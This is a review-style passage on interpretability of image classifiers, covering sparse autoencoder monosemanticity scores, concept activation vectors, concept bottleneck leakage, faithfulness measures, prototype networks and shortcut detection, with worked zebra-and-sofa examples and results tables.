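All these values use embeddings from DINOv2. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP embeddings instead, the original units scored 0.48. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) traced such differences to the geometry of the embeddings. On a small version of ImageNet, the average cosine similarity between two images is 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another network for images and text) and 0.52 in CLIP. CLIP's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images seem similar. The monosemanticity scores followed the same order, with CLIP highest and DINOv3 lowest.

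One of Pach and colleagues' SAEs has an average score of 0.23 with DINOv2 embeddings and 0.62 with CLIP embeddings. Much of this difference disappears if we subtract the original units' score with the same embeddings and divide by 1 minus that score, which gives 0.22 and 0.27. This makes the two networks easier to compare, but the score is still higher for images that look alike.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a replacement that needs no separate network. They describe each image by the set of SAE units that are active in it. For a given unit, they take pairs of images in which it is active and average the overlap between the two sets:

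$$T(B_n,B_m) = \frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cap B_m| + \alpha|B_n\setminus B_m| + \beta|B_m\setminus B_n|}$$

This measure is a ratio version of Tversky's comparison of features. With α and β set to 1, as in the experiments, it is the number of units the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either set.

The researchers reason that a unit for bird wings will often be active alongside units for beaks and feathers, so its images will have similar sets of active units. By the same reasoning, concepts that occur in varied settings would score lower. A zebra in savanna might activate "stripes", "animal" and "grass", and a sofa might activate "stripes", "upholstery" and "room". Their overlap is 1/5, while two photos of zebras in grass could have an overlap of 1. A unit for stripes therefore gets a lower value under the new score for much the same reason as under the old one. The new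 score also depends on the original embedding, because the SAE learned its units from it.

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict how much a class depends on particular units. They trained a simple classifier on the SAE's concept vectors, deleted the unit that mattered most to a class, and measured the fall in accuracy for that class. Across 18 SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings, the fall had a correlation of 0.78 with the new score and 0.72 with the old one. The old score correlated slightly more strongly for DINOv3 (0.88 against 0.84) and clearly more strongly for BLIP2 (0.82 against 0.72). The new score seems most useful for networks such as CLIP, whose embeddings lie close together.

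### One concept split among several units

Both scores examine one unit at a time, so they can't detect when two units each cover part of the same concept. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) shows that this is common when SAEs work on parts of images. Many vision networks divide an image into a grid of patches and compute an embedding for each. A standard SAE handles every patch separately, so shuffling the patch embeddings of a zebra photo would not change its training loss. Training therefore doesn't encourage the SAE to use the same unit for neighbouring patches of grass, and a "grass" unit can fail to activate on some of them while other units activate instead.

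Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's concept vector into two parts. It estimates the first part from neighbouring patches and uses the second for local details such as edges. Training penalises differences between neighbours in the first part. On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. The researchers also used photographs with labelled objects and areas to test how well the best unit for each class matched that class's labelled areas. They expressed the result as a percentage of a trained classifier's score on the same embeddings. For one type of SAE, the spatial version raised this figure from 57.5% to 65.4%. However, it rebuilt the embeddings less accurately, mostly in fine detail.

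Fragments can also lower the measured similarity between images that share a concept. Suppose the zebra photo and the horse photo both contain "animal" and "grass" with a strength of 1, so the cosine similarity of their concept vectors is 1. If the SAE has two grass units and each photo activates a different one, the vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the similarity falls to 0.5. The experiments concern splits within images, so they don't show how often this happens between images. Spatial-SAE also has no term that brings a drawn zebra closer to a photographed one, because it compares only neighbouring patches of the same picture.

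Looking for duplicate units doesn't rule out such splits. Pach and colleagues compared the top 16 images of about 12,000 units and found that only about one pair of units in 4,700 shared any. They concluded that the units represent different concepts. But if an SAE had one unit for photographed zebras and another for drawn ones, those units would share no top images either.

### Concepts shared by images and text

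Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, study how fragments affect units that respond to both images and words. They trained a single SAE on image patches and text inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. In one middle layer, the monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. They infer that SAEs learn clean concepts less easily from images than from text. However, the image and text scores may have different baselines, as the scores for DINOv2 and CLIP do.

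Their method groups patches into regions by position and by how strongly the network relates them to each other. It then trains the SAE so that each unit concentrates on one region and each region uses few units. In the same layer, the average overlap between a unit's patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some of this improvement comes from using the same grouping procedure to train and test the SAE.

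Liao and colleagues tested whether a unit means the same thing in images and text. They had one model describe the image areas that activate the unit. A language model then summarised the images and the text separately and judged whether the summaries agreed. The new method raised the share of units with matching summaries by 4.3% in an early layer. No people checked these judgements in the main procedure, so the result depends on how well the models describe small pieces of images.

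The name given to a unit also depends on which images it is based on. To exclude untidy examples, Liao and colleagues rank images by the strength of the unit's response multiplied by how well its patches match a region. For one unit, the image with the best match shows rice, but the unit responds more strongly to another image, where its patches cover part of a rice-coloured shelf. The researchers treat the shelf as noise, but it suggests that the unit responds at least partly to colour. Someone who saw only the highest-ranked images would call the unit "rice" and have no reason to suspect this.

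## Whether the shared concept is the classifier's reason

Even if a name fits the images that activate a unit most strongly, the classifier may not use that unit to choose its labels. "Stripes connect the zebra photo to the striped sofa" could mean that both pictures show stripes, that the network represents stripes, or that its outputs depend on them. These claims need different evidence, and each can be true when the next is false.

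### Three networks and one pair of images

Two images can share a concept that a network doesn't represent. The zebra and the sofa are both visibly striped. Suppose a network's embedding consists of a single number for upholstery, which is 0 for the zebra and 4 for the sofa. This number is enough to tell animals from furniture, but it doesn't vary with stripes.

A second network adds a number for stripes, which is 3 for both images. An analyst could now build a good concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped". But if the "furniture" score is the upholstery number and the "animal" score is 4 minus that number, changing the stripes number doesn't affect either score.

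Like the earlier two-number network, a third network computes its zebra score as 2 × stripes − upholstery and its sofa score as 2 × upholstery. Its horse score is always 3.

| Image | Zebra score | Horse score | Sofa score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra photo | 6 | 3 | 0 | zebra |
| Zebra photo, stripes set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | horse |
| Striped sofa | 2 | 3 | 8 | sofa |
| Striped sofa, stripes set to 0 | −4 | 3 | 8 | sofa |

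Here the zebra's label depends on stripes, but the sofa's doesn't. An explanation that connects two images by a shared reason therefore has to show that both labels depend on the shared concept.

### Whether the concept is in the picture

The concept that contributes most to a classification can be absent from the image. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested post-hoc bottleneck models, which score an existing network's embedding against a list of concept activation vectors (CAVs) and compute the class from those scores. They used bird photos labelled for 112 concepts. Among correctly classified photos, the concept that contributed most to the predicted class was present in only 55.4%. For an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. "Black throat" was also in the top five.

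Some of these errors may come from how the explanation is worded. A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight, so a negative score and a negative weight give a positive contribution. "White throat" could therefore rank first because its absence counts in favour of the label. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top one was present in 85.4% of correctly classified photos, which fits this explanation. A reader who sees only the words "white throat" would be misled either way.

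They also checked whether the network found the concepts in the right place. For each image, they highlighted the area that contributed most to the top concept's score and checked whether it contained the centre of the relevant body part:

| Share of the image highlighted | Centre of the body part inside |
|---|---|
| One twelfth (8.3%) | 13.3% |
| A quarter | 33.4% |
| Half | 59.0% |

The first column shows about how often an area placed at random would contain the centre, and the highlighted areas did only slightly better. The map for "grey leg" on one bird covered its whole body. These results come from one method and one collection of bird images, and models trained on concept labels for each image would probably do better.

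### One classifier, two probe datasets

Analysts usually find out what a network represents by running it on a probe dataset, a set of images labelled with concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103), to explain the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene.

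Their simplest method predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in each image and reports the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |

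Part of the difference may come from the labels available, since a method can't output "ice rink" if nobody labelled ice rinks. Of 123 single units, 60 also received very different labels from the two collections. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k but "horse" with Pascal.

The comparison of CAVs is harder to dismiss because it used the same 32 concepts in both collections. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, yet both detected the concept well. A random image with the concept scored higher than a random image without it about 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal.

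Two nearly unrelated directions can both detect a concept if several numbers in the embedding rise with it. Suppose images with a ceiling have an average embedding of (4, 4) and images without one average (0, 0). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both separate the groups. If a class score equals the first number, its sensitivity to "ceiling" is 1 when the CAV is (1, 0) and 0 when it is (0, 1). So a CAV can detect a concept well without showing whether the output depends on that concept.

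Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections' different contents cause the disagreement. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, it should presumably be able to recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could learn each concept from a network's embeddings. Their score is high when images with the concept rank above those without it, and it adjusts for how rare each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used probe collection and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

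Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. In all ten scenes they checked, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

That rule may be too strict. A whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of existing embeddings. A network can also combine weak cues. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time, so a network could recognise a bathroom more reliably than any single object in it. A concept being hard to learn is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation that uses it, but not proof that the explanation is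 wrong.

The third problem was the number of concepts, since some methods use more than a thousand. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in an image and to predict which of four classes the network had chosen. For the concept explanations, the last column gives the accuracy of the class that follows from the concepts people marked:

| Explanation | Present concepts that people found | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
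|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Ten example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only images for which the correct concepts led to the network's output, so any score below 100% came from mistakes in recognising concepts. Even so, concept explanations were barely better than example images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, based mainly on participants' preferences. In the study, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. However, participants were already worse at recognising concepts with 16 than with 8.

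Later work has fixed some of these problems. CounTEX, for example, needs no probe images. The bird benchmark by Aysel and colleagues confirms that explanations built on CAVs can name the wrong concepts, even when the probe images come from the same collection as the test images.

### Concept scores that carry something else

The output of a concept bottleneck model has to depend on its concept scores, but the number called "striped" may not measure only stripes.

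Researchers call one form of this problem leakage. A concept score leaks if it carries information about the class, or about the data in general, that the concept's name doesn't cover. Suppose "striped" is a model's only concept, and zebra photos score about 0.9 while striped sofas score about 0.7. A reader would take both scores to mean "striped". But the second part of the model can output "zebra" above 0.8 and "sofa" below it, so the difference between animal and furniture has leaked into the score. Rounding both scores to 1 removes the leak. The model then has to give both kinds of image the same label, which shows that its list of concepts was too short.

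High accuracy on the labels doesn't show that the concept scores are right. Some models are designed to let extra information bypass the concepts. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) compared one of these with an ordinary bottleneck model on photos of celebrities. The model with the bypass was worse at recognising the concepts (76.8% against 81.3%) but slightly better at the final task (84.8% against 84.0%). Leakage could produce the same pattern in a model with no designed bypass.

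A score can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept's local region as a smallest set of pixels sufficient to determine whether the concept is present. For "striped", this might be the zebra's flank. The paper proposes three tests.

The first looks for the change outside the region that alters the score most. If g is the score for concept j and L is its local region in image x, the test computes

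$$\max_{x'}\; |g_j(x')-g_j(x)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x'_a=x_a \text{ for every pixel } a\in L$$

A large value means someone can change the "striped" score without changing the stripes. But the search can return pixel patterns that no camera would produce, so this is a very strict test.

The second test uses only real images. Given one image, it searches for another with the same true value for the concept but a score as different as possible. This is the most relevant test for images that look different, because a zebra photo and a zebra drawing should both score high for "striped". But a failure is harder to interpret, because the stripes themselves also differ between the two images.

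The third test covers parts of the image with a constant colour. Covering the flank should change the "striped" score a lot, and covering the grass should hardly change it.

Raman and colleagues report that many bottleneck models fail such tests. They found failures even with simple artificial pictures of triangles and squares, where no irrelevant feature indicated the concept. They attribute the failures to models that can't always separate one concept from another. In real photos, hooves and grass appear together so often that a score for one may partly measure the other.

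### Reproducing the output from the explanation

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) examine how well explanations built from discovered concepts account for a network's output. Each method they tested came with its own measure of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation identifies what the output depends on.

Some measures delete the most important concepts and check how much the network's performance falls. Kumar and Ahuja reject these because nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others. For example, greying out a zebra's stripes also removes part of the zebra. The altered image or embedding may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the network's response reveals little about how it treats ordinary images.

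Other measures try to reproduce the network's output from the explanation. The measure for ICE, a concept discovery method, rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and passes it through the network's last layer. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network with about a million parameters to rebuild the embedding. No reader could do these calculations in their head, and neither measure uses the importance that the explanation assigns to each concept.

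Kumar and Ahuja's replacement, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), only multiplies and adds. It predicts the score for class i as

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}\,u_{ik}$$

where u is the strength of concept k in the image and α is its importance for the class. SURF then compares the predictions with the network's real outputs for all classes, both as raw scores and as probabilities. For probabilities, the error for one image is

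$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-\hat p_i|$$

If the network gives zebra, horse and sofa probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation leads to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the error is 0.2, because that share of the probability is on sofa instead of zebra.

To test the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew. The last layer of their classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum, so using its own weights as concepts gives a perfect explanation. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. The error should be zero at first and then rise:

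| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure gave its best result to the completely random explanation, and ICE's didn't detect the random importances. Only SURF passed. The explanation with random importances still led to the network's top class for 97.5% of images, so checking only the top class would have missed the problem.

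They then used SURF to test seven methods with five concepts per class, on the same classifier:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | Search for concepts that preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | Repeated non-negative factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
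| MCD | Several directions per concept | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | Several directions per concept, from image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. CDISCO, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT did no better than random concepts on probability error. Sparse autoencoders did best, but their explanations still differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average in a second task, estimating people's ages.

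These results count against some methods more than others. CRAFT usually led to the right top class, while random concepts did so for only 1.3% of images. Its importances come from a sensitivity analysis and weren't designed to add up to a class score, so part of its error may come from scale. Adding them up still gives the wrong score. Most of the methods also learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so their predictions for other classes are unreliable.

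Adding more concepts didn't reliably help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and their gains levelled off. SURF is also limited to a network's last layer. Like a comparison of written descriptions, it can't distinguish a cause from something that always appears with it.

Some researchers therefore measure several properties separately. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), for example, tests whether stronger changes to the relevant parts of an image produce larger changes in a concept's score, and measures how much the explanation varies between runs. A wrong explanation can be stable, so the second test can't replace the first.

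### Sets of concepts that keep or change a label

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) erases several concepts from an embedding at once and checks the label. It defines two kinds of concept set. A sufficient set, which the paper calls abductive, preserves the label when the program keeps its concepts, whatever happens to the others. A contrastive set changes the label when the program erases its concepts and keeps the rest. Both must be minimal, meaning that the set no longer meets its definition if any concept is dropped from it.

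If C is the full list of concepts, a the embedding, h the last part of the network and k the original label, the conditions for a set X are

$$h\bigl(\mathrm{erase}(a,\,C\setminus X)\bigr)=k \qquad\text{and}\qquad h\bigl(\mathrm{erase}(a,\,X)\bigr)\neq k$$

for sufficient and contrastive sets respectively. These short forms assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one. Without this assumption, a program would have to try every combination of the other concepts, and with 300 concepts there are far too many. The assumption fails if a concept in the image counts against its label.

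Suppose a classifier outputs "zebra" if 2 × stripes + animal + grass is at least 3. The zebra photo has a 1 for each concept, so its total is 4. Stripes and animal together are enough for the label, and so are stripes and grass. Erasing stripes changes the label, as does erasing both animal and grass.

| Image | Concepts present | Total | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
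| Zebra photo | stripes, animal, grass | 4 | {stripes, animal}, {stripes, grass} | {stripes}, {animal, grass} |
| Zebra drawing | stripes, animal | 3 | {stripes, animal} | {stripes}, {animal} |
| Horse photo | animal, grass | 2 | not labelled "zebra" | not labelled "zebra" |

The drawing and the horse each share two concepts with the zebra photo, so a list of shared concepts can't distinguish them. The sets show that "stripes" and "animal" together are a sufficient reason for both the drawing and the photo. They also show that "grass" can replace "animal" in the photo, so erasing one concept at a time would make both "grass" and "animal" seem irrelevant there.

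Canizales and colleagues applied this to three kinds of classifier, using satellite images and photos of animals and vehicles. They took the concepts' directions from CLIP's text network. In each of the four groups of images they discuss in most detail, such as correctly labelled cars, at least one method of erasing concepts needed five or fewer sets of concepts to cover every image. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than larger sets, which fits the evidence that people can handle only a few concepts.

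But one image can have hundreds of minimal sets, so no single set can count as the reason for its label. For the cars, the same search found an average of 548 sufficient sets per image with one erasure method and 92 with another. With a third, slower method, it found none in the time allowed.

Some common sets were also strange. One for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and one for satellite images of crops contained only "fairy". The classifier may rely on odd cues, or the direction for "fairy" may represent something else in satellite images. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to deletion applies here too, since an embedding without most of its concepts may be unlike any the classifier has processed. Editing the picture and running the classifier again would help check the most important sets.

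### Concepts that a person can inspect and correct

Colamonaco and colleagues (ICML 2026) built the inspection into the model. Their prototype-grounded models cut an image into parts and match each part to one of a limited number of prototypes, which are small example pictures. Each part is assigned its prototype's list of concepts, and the model computes the class from those concepts. The concept scores are 1 or 0, which avoids leakage through fractional values.

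A person can look through the whole table of prototypes. If only two have the concept "striped", then "striped" means to this model that some part of the image resembles one of those two. One prototype could come from a photograph of a flank and the other from an ink drawing, so the table would show how the model connects pictures that look different. If the only striped prototype came from a photograph, the model would have to match a drawn flank to that prototype or miss its stripes.

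The model learns its prototypes partly by minimising the squared pixel difference between each prototype and the parts it represents. This would favour a grey blur for stripes in varying positions. But halfway through training, the program replaces every prototype with the closest real image part. It also computes each prototype's embedding from its picture, so the embedding can't contain anything the picture doesn't show.

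On birds, these models recognised 90.0% of concepts and 63.4% of species, almost the same as an ordinary bottleneck model (89.9% and 63.6%). On faces, they recognised somewhat fewer concepts than the ordinary model (78.5% against 81.3%).

Colamonaco and colleagues tested corrections by training models on pictures of digits with some wrong concept labels, which left some prototypes with the wrong digit as their concept. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Wrong digits are easy to spot, so a reviewer would probably find fewer errors in a table of beaks and feathers.

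Cutting out a part also guarantees that the covered pixels didn't affect how the model matched it. The bird experiment lacks this guarantee because it treated the whole image as one part. Another neural network does the matching, and the table doesn't show whether it matched two flanks by stripes or colour. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives people more to check.

### Tests for a claimed link

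Suppose a classifier labels both the zebra photo and the zebra drawing "zebra", and an explanation names stripes as the shared reason. The claim should pass these tests:

1. People who haven't seen the explanation find stripes in both pictures.
2. A CAV learned from photos ranks striped drawings above plain ones, and a CAV learned from drawings does the same for photos. The result holds with a second probe dataset, and CAVs learned from random images fail.
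3. Covering the grass in the photo or the blank paper in the drawing barely changes the "striped" score, while covering the animal's flank lowers it.
4. Removing the stripes lowers the zebra score in each picture, by clearly more than an equally large edit that leaves the stripes alone.
5. At least one minimal sufficient set that includes stripes is the same for both pictures.
6. Adding stripes to the horse photo raises its zebra score.

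The first test concerns the pictures, and the next two concern what the network represents. Passing only those three is enough to show that both pictures are striped and that the network detects the stripes, but not that the stripes led to the labels. The fourth and sixth tests depend on the quality of the edits, so repeating them with a different image editor helps.

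## What people conclude from groups of images and the errors they find

Even a faithful explanation can mislead its reader. For example, a program might show five photos that a classifier treats like a photo of a zebra, all of striped animals in grass. The viewer has to work out whether the classifier relies on the stripes, the grass or both, and then decide whether it should.

### Trespassers on a railway

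In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) studied how people judge a classifier from groups of photos. They showed 59 participants pictures of people near railway tracks, each labeled "dangerous" or "not dangerous" by a simulated AI. Participants first said whether the label was correct. They then saw five other photos that supposedly activated the AI similarly, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

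The researchers varied four features of the five photos: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, what they were doing, and the background. Each feature matched the original picture in either all five photos or only two or three. Each participant completed 128 trials, which covered all 16 combinations.

If the distance varies, the AI has treated people close to the tracks like people farther away, which is a serious flaw in a judgement of danger. If the background stays the same, the AI may be relying on scenery that has nothing to do with danger. A careful judge should therefore prefer photos in which the distance, direction and action stay the same and the background varies. The average ratings were:

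| Feature | Same in all five photos | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 (not significant) |

Participants gave lower ratings when the photos suggested that the AI ignored a relevant difference, especially distance. But they didn't penalise a repeated background. For 40 of the 59 participants, the average ratings for repeated and varied backgrounds differed by less than 5 points. Of the rest, 14 rated the repeated background higher and 5 rated the varied one higher.

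When the distance varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They therefore preferred an AI that seemed to use the background but not the distance to one that seemed to use neither. The evidence for this is weaker because an analysis with five factors (the four features and whether the participant agreed with the label) tests 31 effects, and one or two should fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. This effect had a p-value of 0.014, and the more specific patterns that Müller and Klausing report were closer to the threshold.

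Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered the easier question of whether the features in the photos matter for danger. Someone answering that question would ignore the background, because it doesn't affect the danger. Alternatively, a constant background may have made the relevant differences easier to see. The study can't show whether participants noticed the repetition, because they weren't asked what the AI relied on.

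Participants had been told in an instruction video that the photos could be too similar and that the AI might then fail on other images. The repetition was also obvious, because every photo showed the same scene. A real classifier might instead return photos that were all taken in sunny weather, which is harder to spot. However, the participants were not railway experts, and the AI was not real.

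In an earlier study by Müller, participants also gave lower ratings when the photos generalised. If the original showed someone walking on the tracks, participants rated photos of various activities there as low as photos that all showed the same wrong action. Other studies found that concept explanations help people detect a classifier's biases, but Müller and Klausing note that those explanations typically isolated a single feature, such as a watermark.

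How much a repeated feature tells a viewer about the classifier also depends on how common that feature is in the collection. If half the photos share a background and the classifier ignores backgrounds, all the photos in a group of five will have that background about 3% of the time. If 90% of the photos share it, this will happen about 59% of the time. A viewer who sees only the five photos can't tell how common the background is in the collection.

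### Photos that match for an unexpected reason

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds the comparison with other images into the classifier. It compares parts of a photo with prototypes, which are parts of training photos, and computes the label from the similarities. The explanation takes the form "this looks like that", with the two parts shown side by side. If d is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, the similarity is

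$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. A score of 4 requires a distance of about 0.02.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that such an explanation works only if two parts get a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to people. They tested both directions of this condition on three networks trained to recognise birds.

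In one experiment, researchers took photos in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. They then moved the match elsewhere by changing pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people can't see. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach even more closely than it had matched the head. The network still labelled the species correctly.

In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used image compression instead of specially designed noise. They heavily compressed the training photos of 100 of the 200 species, which left faint marks in them. Compressed test photos of these species matched their prototypes well. The uncompressed originals look almost the same, but their similarity to the prototypes was much lower. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks, which a viewer comparing two similar bird parts would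 have had no reason to suspect.

The compression result matters more in practice because people often collect training photos from several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues present their findings as a call for caution rather than a case against prototypes. They report that extra training makes the matches more robust but reduces accuracy. They are more concerned about medical images, where a strange match is harder to spot than a head matched to a stomach.

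People's similarity ratings also agree poorly with the networks' scores, though the evidence is uneven. In *HIVE* (2021), people rated how similar image parts were to the prototypes of ProtoTree, a related network. Their ratings correlated at only 0.06 with the network's scores. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither of them significant. The reported p-values correspond to about ten data points, so this test could have detected only a very strong relationship. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and for hiding the networks' similarity values from them.

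Part of the problem is that "this looks like that" doesn't specify how the two are alike. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) found that different photos can match the same prototype because of hue, texture or contrast, and proposed listing how important each was. *This looks like what?* (2025) still described it as unclear whether a similarity score reflects colour or shape. It suggested adding descriptions from a vision-language model, but noted that these would show what that model detects in a prototype, which may not be what the classifier uses.

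Making prototypes look more like the input doesn't solve this. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures resemblance with LPIPS and a similar learned metric, because collecting human judgements at that scale wasn't feasible. Its prototypes scored 17% better on average than those of the best competing method. This suggests viewers would find its matches convincing, but those in the compression experiment were convincing too.

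*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) separates what a part is from how it looks. The method assigns each position in an image to one of 1,024 learned concepts, with at most 16 concepts per image. It then gives each concept in the image a code for its appearance, so two wheels that look very different can have the same concept but different codes. A simple classifier that used only these descriptions labelled 83.2% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 83.4% for the original DINOv2 embeddings. The concepts and codes have no names, so people still have to work out from examples what each one stands for.

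### Causes that move around the picture

One practical use of grouping images is to find errors with a common cause. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error attribute as a property that makes a classifier perform much worse on images of a class:

$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

Here e is the error rate, and the two sets are the images of class y with the attribute and those without it. If a classifier mislabels 60% of zebra drawings but only 5% of other zebra pictures, "drawing" is an error attribute. The misclassified drawings might include a woodcut, a cartoon and a child's crayon picture, which don't look much alike.

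SpRAy, a 2019 method by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, groups images by their heat maps. It can reveal a shortcut, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label but isn't part of its meaning. In one collection, 15% to 20% of the horse photos had a watermark, and a classifier could use the watermark to recognise horses.

Heat maps record where the important pixels are, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing images position by position. Suppose one map highlights a watermark in the bottom left corner, and another highlights the same watermark in the top right. The maps don't overlap, so their cosine similarity is 0. A third map that highlights a tuft of grass in the bottom left could have a similarity of 1 with the first. Hinns and Martens (2024) demonstrated this in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* by placing handwritten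 digits in the four corners of a larger picture. SpRAy grouped the pictures mainly by corner, not by the digit's shape.

Describing image areas by words instead of positions avoids this problem. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to describe the areas that heat maps highlighted. Each image then becomes a row of 1s and 0s showing which concepts were found in it, and a program looks for combinations of concepts associated with a label. For ambulances, it might find "cross sign and flash light", wherever these appear in the images. An analyst can also check a specific suspicion, such as whether the classifier uses the blue sky.

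Balayn and colleagues used people instead of segmentation software because the software they tried outlined a whole ambulance as one object and labelled it a bus. They also found that ACE, which clusters image segments, tended to group patches by simple visual properties such as colour. They tested their own method on classifiers with planted biases. But the method depends on heat maps to choose the image areas. Like other comparisons of descriptions, it also finds associations without changing the images.

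Hinns and Martens do change the images. A segmentation program divides each picture into named segments, and another program blurs, recolours or redraws one segment at a time. A counterfactual frequency table counts how often this changes the classifier's label, pooling all segments with the same name:

$$\mathrm{CoF}(l)=\sum_{x}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{segment } j \text{ of image } x \text{ has name } l \text{ and editing it changes the label}\bigr]$$

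They applied this to a classifier of human actions whose training photos of climbing all showed rock walls. Rocks accounted for 46.2% of the label changes for climbing, and trees, the next most common segment, for 11.7%. The classifier was right on 99.4% of training photos but only 21.4% of test photos, in which climbers used indoor walls. The table showed the likely cause without using the test photos. But rocks may fill much of a climbing photo, so blurring them could change the label partly because it damages so much of the picture.

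A rare shortcut is harder to find by counting. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse photos in a collection of horses and zebras, or 5% of all photos. The results depend on what the counts are divided by:

| Segment | Share of all photos in which editing it changed the label | Share of detected segments for which editing changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Grass | 4.6% | 15% or less |
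| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |
| Rock | 1% or less | 21.7% |

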